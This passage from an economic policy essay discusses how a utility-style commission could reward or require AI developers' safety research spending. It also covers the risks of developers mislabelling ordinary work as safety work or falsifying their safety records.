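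Equal treatment also does not favour safety over capability. A researcher who makes models more powerful would earn the developer as much as one who tests them for dangerous behaviour, and the more powerful model might bring in new customers.

### A separate return for safety work

The commission could instead allow a profit on safety spending alone. The surplus on $1 billion of chips is worth about $48 million at the time of purchase, so an immediate profit of just under 5% on safety salaries would match it. On $1 billion of salaries, customers would pay about $48 million more than under pass-through.

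Vipra and Korinek suggest requiring safety research instead of rewarding it. Regulators could make developers invest in it in proportion to their risks, just as banks have to hold capital in proportion to theirs. If the requirement were 5% of spending on chips and shareholders had to pay it, a developer that bought $100 billion of chips would have to spend $5 billion on safety research. That is slightly more than the $4.8 billion its surplus is worth, so the developer would no longer gain by buying chips it didn't need. If customers paid instead, the requirement would still produce the research but would leave the incentive to overbuild unchanged.

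Both methods depend on telling safety work from other work. Research that stops a model from ignoring instructions makes it safer and easier to sell, so a developer could honestly call much of its ordinary work safety research. When a company reports on its own safety and money depends on the result, its records may also be false, as Southern California Edison's were. A commission would need separate accounts, which PG&E lacked, and outside researchers to check that the developer had done the safety work. The commission should pay for tests whether or not they find problems.
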